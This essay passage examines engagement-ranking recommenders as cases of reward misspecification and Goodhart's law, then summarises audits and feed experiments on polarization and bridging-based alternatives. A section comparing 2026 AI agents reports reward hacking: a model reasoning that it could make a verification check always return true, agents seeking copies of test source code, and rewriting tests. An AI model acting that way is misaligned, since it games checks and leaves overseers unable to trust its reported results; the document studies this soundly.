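AI safety researchers use recommenders as an example of a badly specified reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) write that YouTube's emphasis on watch time harmed user satisfaction and led the site to recommend extreme political content, though other researchers dispute the claim about extreme content. They tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID response, blood sugar control and an Atari game. In five cases, optimizing the flawed reward reduced the true one, and more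 capable agents often did better on the flawed reward and worse on the true one. In one simulation, an agent that was supposed to shorten commutes was rewarded for average speed. It stopped cars from merging onto the highway so that the traffic already there never had to slow down.

Pan and colleagues sort such mistakes into three types, and all three appear in the company records. Facebook misweighted its reward when it gave a five-word insult as many points as 30 likes. YouTube made an "ontological" mistake, which means it measured the wrong quantity, when it used watch time as a proxy for satisfaction. A launch test that ends after ten days has the wrong scope, because it measures something relevant over too short a period.

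These terms describe the reward, while "hacking" describes what optimization does with it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving), π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected total reward. Showing the short explanation, video B in the earlier example, and showing the regretted video C are two such policies, so watch time is hackable. But that is a low bar. If the system can choose any policy, including randomized ones, Skalse and colleagues prove that the only unhackable proxies are trivial, such as one that ranks every policy exactly as the goal does. It is more informative to ask whether optimization did move a feed toward worse policies. The best evidence that it did is the decline in feed quality that many Facebook users reported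 after the 2018 change.

### Four ways for the link to break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and a goal. These mechanisms often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. On the platform whose predictions of survey answers had a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, items with predictions three standard deviations above average would have real answers only 0.6 standard deviations above average, on average, if the relationship is linear. Selecting on the predictions still helps, but much of the apparent gain is noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to allow for the noise. However, shrinking every score by the same proportion wouldn't change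 the order of a feed, so the correction helps only where some scores are noisier than others.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes a proxy into a range where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. This clearly happens in the two-selves model with rising value, where longer sessions mean happier users up to six items and less happy users beyond that. The same may have happened with watch time at YouTube, but the company published no satisfaction figures that would show a turning point.

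Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of the length of a language model's answers. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers take more words, but selecting for length then just makes answers longer. Similarly, close friends comment on each other's posts, but provoking two strangers into commenting doesn't make them close.

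Adversarial Goodhart, in which someone with different goals exploits the metric, is the type best documented in the company records. YouTube creators did this with misleading thumbnails, and page owners in Kosovo and Macedonia did it with copied posts.

### Objections to calling it reward hacking

The metric may have worked as the company intended. If YouTube's real goal was revenue, longer viewing was a success and the harm fell on users. Carvalho notes that many social media platforms choose metrics that benefit whoever runs the recommender. If YouTube did this, it had a conflict of interest, and the term "reward hacking" would make a business decision sound like a technical accident. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a benevolent platform could harm users in the same way by mistake, but they don't show that YouTube was benevolent.

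The objection is weaker for Facebook, because MSI also failed commercially when, within about a year, it stopped being an effective way to increase sessions. Calling a metric's failure reward hacking therefore makes sense only relative to a stated purpose. Both companies' metrics failed to some degree when judged by users' satisfaction, but if the purpose is the company's own interests, the case for reward hacking is decent for Facebook and poor for YouTube.

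People also did much of the gaming. Facebook employees chose to give a comment 30 points, and Polish campaign staff chose to post more attacks. "Goodharting" describes both better than "reward hacking" because people, not an AI system, made these choices. The ranker played a smaller part by learning which posts would prompt comments and placing them higher.

Many rankers predict rather than plan. X's ranker, for example, sorts posts by predicted engagement but doesn't plan how to make someone reply more next month. But Skalse and colleagues' definition of "optimising" doesn't require a plan. It covers any search process that tends to move toward policies with a higher proxy reward, which plausibly includes a company's cycle of training, testing and launching.

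*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also applies the term to a model that only classified chest X-rays. The model learned to recognize scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common instead of learning to detect pneumonia, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The comparison with recommenders is imperfect because that model's predictions failed, whereas a ranker can predict clicks perfectly and still serve people badly.

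Some newer recommenders are clear cases of reward hacking. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) examines a language model that learned to recommend products through reinforcement learning, with a conventional recommender scoring its choices. The language model's recommendations collapsed onto a small number of items. The scorer did contain personal information, since it put 3,407 different items first for different users when it ranked a catalog of beauty products directly. Random rewards didn't cause the collapse either. The language model had exploited the part of the score that doesn't depend on the user, so its recommendations lost the personalization they were meant to have.

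### Compared with the agents of 2026

Current AI agents go well beyond this. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. One OpenAI model wrote during training that it could "circumvent verify to always return true", which would have disabled the check on its own work. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* still set adversarial Goodhart aside on the grounds that its models weren't powerful enough for such strategies.

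*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacking into four levels. A model can exploit surface features that correlate with high scores, take shortcuts that look like real reasoning, manipulate the evaluator, or tamper with the environment, for instance by rewriting the tests. A ranker that promotes lurid titles exploits surface features. A recommender comes closest to tampering when it changes the tastes of the people whose clicks provide its score, which happens without any intent in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation.

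The difference affects how well fixes work. Rogero describes agents that lost access to a test's source code and went looking for copies on other sites. When Facebook reduced the weight of angry reactions, its ranker could not look for a way around the change, but the publishers and parties whose reach depended on the formula could.

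## What audits and experiments show about engagement ranking and its alternatives

### Twenty tweets per person

Formal models can show when engagement and satisfaction would diverge, but not how far they have diverged on a live feed. Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranker picked for each person, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, judging what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

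Milli and colleagues report the results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet. If ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 SD would mean that the average tweet chosen by the algorithm scored higher than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

| Rating | Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological ones |
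|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 SD |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

Earlier research had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but that could reflect whom people choose to follow. This study compared two feeds for the same person, so the extra anger came from the ranker. Results were similar when the language model GPT-4 labeled the content of the tweets.

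Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but the proxy failed on political tweets, where the ranker picked angrier material that people said they wanted less. The overall gain in stated preference was also tiny compared with the ranker's effect on use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which people on Twitter's long-running chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

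Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's tweets by stated preference. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed. This feed was less angry and hostile than Twitter's, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side, apparently because people don't mind hostility much when it's aimed at their opponents.

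Changing how the method breaks ties largely fixed this. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie, and the original version ordered them at random. When Milli and colleagues instead favored tweets without out-group hostility, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer tilted toward the reader's own side. Both versions chose from only about twenty tweets, half of them already picked for engagement. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side.

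### What happens when people change feeds

The audit recorded reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes. To look for lasting effects, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But political knowledge, disagreement over issues and affective polarization (the gap between people's feelings toward their own political side and toward the other) did not change significantly.

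The chronological feeds showed people more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook. One likely reason is that the normal rankers also contained quality filters. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with Meta's whole system, and provides little evidence about the effects of ranking purely by engagement.

The results on X were more mixed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Three quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed, so the experiment tested both switching it on and switching it off.

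Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved political views to the right by 0.12 SD. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off changed none of the political attitudes. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

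Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because people keep following the accounts an algorithm introduced, even after they turn it off. Users who switched to the algorithm followed more conservative activists, and as a result their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. If this explanation is right, Meta's null result doesn't show that its algorithms had no political effect, because the chronological feeds already reflected earlier recommendations. The baseline in the Twitter audit would also have reflected earlier recommendations. But people who had deliberately chosen X's chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

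It's also unclear whether the shift to the right is a case of Goodharting. X's ranker favored conservative posts, which could be a side effect of maximizing engagement or could reflect what the company's owner, Elon Musk, wanted. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found a similar tilt before Musk bought Twitter, so his preferences are less likely to explain all of it.

### Does YouTube lead people to extreme videos?

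The best-known accusation against engagement ranking, made by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci in 2018, is that YouTube's recommender draws people toward ever more extreme videos because these keep them watching. In 2019 Ledwich and Zaitsev reported that the algorithm tended to favor mainstream media over radical channels, according to the literature review in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026).

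Researchers disagree partly because they test different things. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) used 100,000 sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate viewers. Recommendations led them, especially the right-leaning ones, to ideologically biased and increasingly radical content. This shows where the recommender can lead an account that follows it, but not how many people reach that content or what they would have watched otherwise.

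Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, studied how many people watch extremist and "alternative" YouTube channels. Alternative channels promote discredited views in a milder form. The researchers tracked the browsers of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, recording the videos people watched and the recommendations beside them. Most viewing of these channels came from a small group with high levels of racial and gender resentment, who often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Among people who didn't subscribe to any such channel, 3% watched one of their videos after a recommendation. That share is small, but 3% of YouTube's audience would still be a lot of people.

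In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues estimated what YouTube users would have watched if they had only followed recommendations. They had four bots watch the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the other three picked only from YouTube's recommendations, for instance by always taking the top video in the sidebar. Across 125 histories, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos on average than the real users. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. When a bot switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations nearly vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

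These results are compatible with those from the sock puppets, because a far-right viewer can get slanted recommendations that are still milder than the videos they choose themselves. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference to the user's own preference. This may understate YouTube's influence, since years of earlier recommendations may have helped form that preference.

Even if a recommender serves slanted videos, they may not change anyone's mind. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered either two options from each side or three from the side of the video just watched and one from the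 other. The slanted version changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarizing effect. In the fourth, participants watched sequences that either became more extreme or stayed constant, and this didn't shift attitudes substantially either.

A session of 15 to 30 minutes can't rule out effects that build up over years, or effects on a small vulnerable group. YouTube also changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce borderline content, so tracking studies from after that date may have missed an earlier problem. Liu and colleagues partly address this problem by making their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's current ones. The claim that YouTube radicalizes ordinary viewers in large numbers looks weak for the years since 2019 and unproven for the years before. YouTube's clickbait problem is a much better example of Goodharting than radicalization is.

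### Ranking for something else

A value-aligned recommender is one designed to serve goals of users or society beyond engagement. In their 2021 paper on the subject, Stray and colleagues describe how companies usually attempt this. Staff notice a problem such as clickbait, train a classifier on examples that people have labeled, and use it to push such items down. This has worked for many problems, but it is slow and mostly deals with the ones that designers happen to notice. The paper proposes four directions instead:

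- Better measures of whether a recommender is aligned, such as the well-being surveys that governments already use.
- Participation by the people affected. For one food delivery charity, drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build models of their own preferences, which then voted on how to match deliveries.
- Interactive learning, in which the recommender learns a user's values through continuing exchanges with them instead of from a fixed dataset.
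- Informed judgment, which gives more weight to what people think after reflection than to their immediate reactions.

Most of the platforms that Cunningham and colleagues drew on gave substantial weight to quality scores, and participants generally believed that these improve long-run retention. The public examples suggest that the benefit takes time to appear. After YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks but had recovered and risen by three months. Facebook users whose feeds were ranked with fewer quality terms were more active after one month but less active after two years. In both cases, an ordinary launch test would have measured a loss in engagement from favoring quality and missed the later gain.

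Several platforms also reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys in ranking "far from pervasive". Most platforms at the workshop used them, but platforms that send staff to a workshop on such signals may not be typical.

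Even when users have direct control, the default setting strongly affects what they choose. When Meta let people opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did so, compared with 35% who left them hidden when that was the default.

Bridging-based ranking, another alternative, favors content that people on different sides of a divide value. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with politically diverse engagement tended to be much higher in quality than comments that appealed to only one side. Twitter's Community Notes uses a similar rule to decide which user-written corrections to show.

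The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes a 2026 experiment by Jason Burton and co-authors that compared bridging with engagement directly. 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about political and social questions. Another 1,000 then stated their beliefs, read a feed of three posts and stated their beliefs again. Bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. A ranker designed to make people's collective judgments more accurate did so. The feed of posts approved by a participant's own political side left beliefs more polarized and less accurate than any other feed, but participants rated it as more insightful, so asking people whether they liked their feed would not have revealed the problem.

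### Re-ranking live feeds

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a new ranker on real X feeds without the platform's cooperation, which such tests used to require. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and re-ordered it before it appeared. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

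The experiment ran for ten days per person in the summer of 2024, and the extension changed feeds only on the last seven. Among the 1,256 people who finished, those whose extension pushed flagged posts down felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, on a 0-to-100 scale, and those shown extra flagged posts felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect to roughly three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the 2.11-degree effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06. People who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the survey after the experiment did not show this effect.

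Neither change had a significant effect on engagement, but the results don't rule out a drop large enough for platforms to care about. People shown fewer flagged posts reshared 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, though this difference could be due to chance.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on a larger scale. It tested five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 desktop users over six months around the 2024 US election. Three of the rankers had won a peer-reviewed competition.

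| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Lower, not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Lower, not significant |
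| Add News | Inserted articles from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 SD |

Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 SD, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th on a bell curve. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt less warmly toward their own party.

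Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, changes of 12 to 22 seconds. Nobody knows why X differed. The increase suggests that X's ranker wasn't already maximizing the time users spent there, so a change that helps society doesn't always have to hurt the company.

Users' reported experience on the platforms worsened by 0.038 SD, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Well-being didn't change, and neither did news knowledge, which Add News was meant to improve. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests that seeing more news about the other side may just be unpleasant. The organizers also hadn't tested the rankers on users beforehand. The version that ranked bridging posts higher and toxic ones lower looks the most promising, since it reduced polarization without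 significantly worsening people's experience.

The polarization result is modest evidence by itself. It was one of ten main outcomes and only passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. If none of the rankers had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten would pass. The result is more believable because all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect.

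### What a trial on some users can't measure

The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens. Treated users also kept seeing posts by people whose own feeds hadn't changed. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, partly because less polarized people share less polarizing material.

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) used simulations to estimate such effects in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitting a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. Giving every simulated user a chronological feed modestly reduced engagement, but it spread attention over more accounts and made audiences less segregated. An experiment like Meta's, which surveyed individuals, couldn't have detected these changes in attention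 and segregation. Pisani and colleagues also designed a change that increased engagement and diversity and reduced segregation, but its effects on diversity and segregation were only about a tenth as large as the chronological feed's. The model treats the posts by politicians and outlets as fixed, so it too leaves out how they would respond.

How the people who write posts respond to a new ranker could matter more than anything these trials measured. Stray and colleagues hope that journalists and politicians would write more constructively if constructive posts reached more people, and some probably would. But no publisher had a reason to study the rankers in a trial of 9,386 people. If a whole platform used a bridging score, anyone who found an easy way to raise theirs could make a lot of money.

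A bridging score is itself a proxy metric. Diverse Approval, for example, uses a language model to predict approval from both parties instead of counting it. A creator could learn which phrases make the model rate a post as compassionate or balanced, much as creators learned which thumbnails get clicks. Even real approval from both sides is an imperfect target. Recipes and animal videos would do well, which is presumably why Diverse Approval only accepts replacements that are also about political or social issues. A true but divisive report might do badly, and in Burton's experiment, agreement and accuracy required different rankers.

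Random surveys that don't feed into the ranking are harder to game, because creators can't choose who answers and gain nothing directly from a good answer. Stray and colleagues recommend watching for unintended effects. Their own trial shows the need for this, since polarization and users' experience moved in opposite directions. A larger test may follow, as the challenge's organizers are building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create feeds of this kind.
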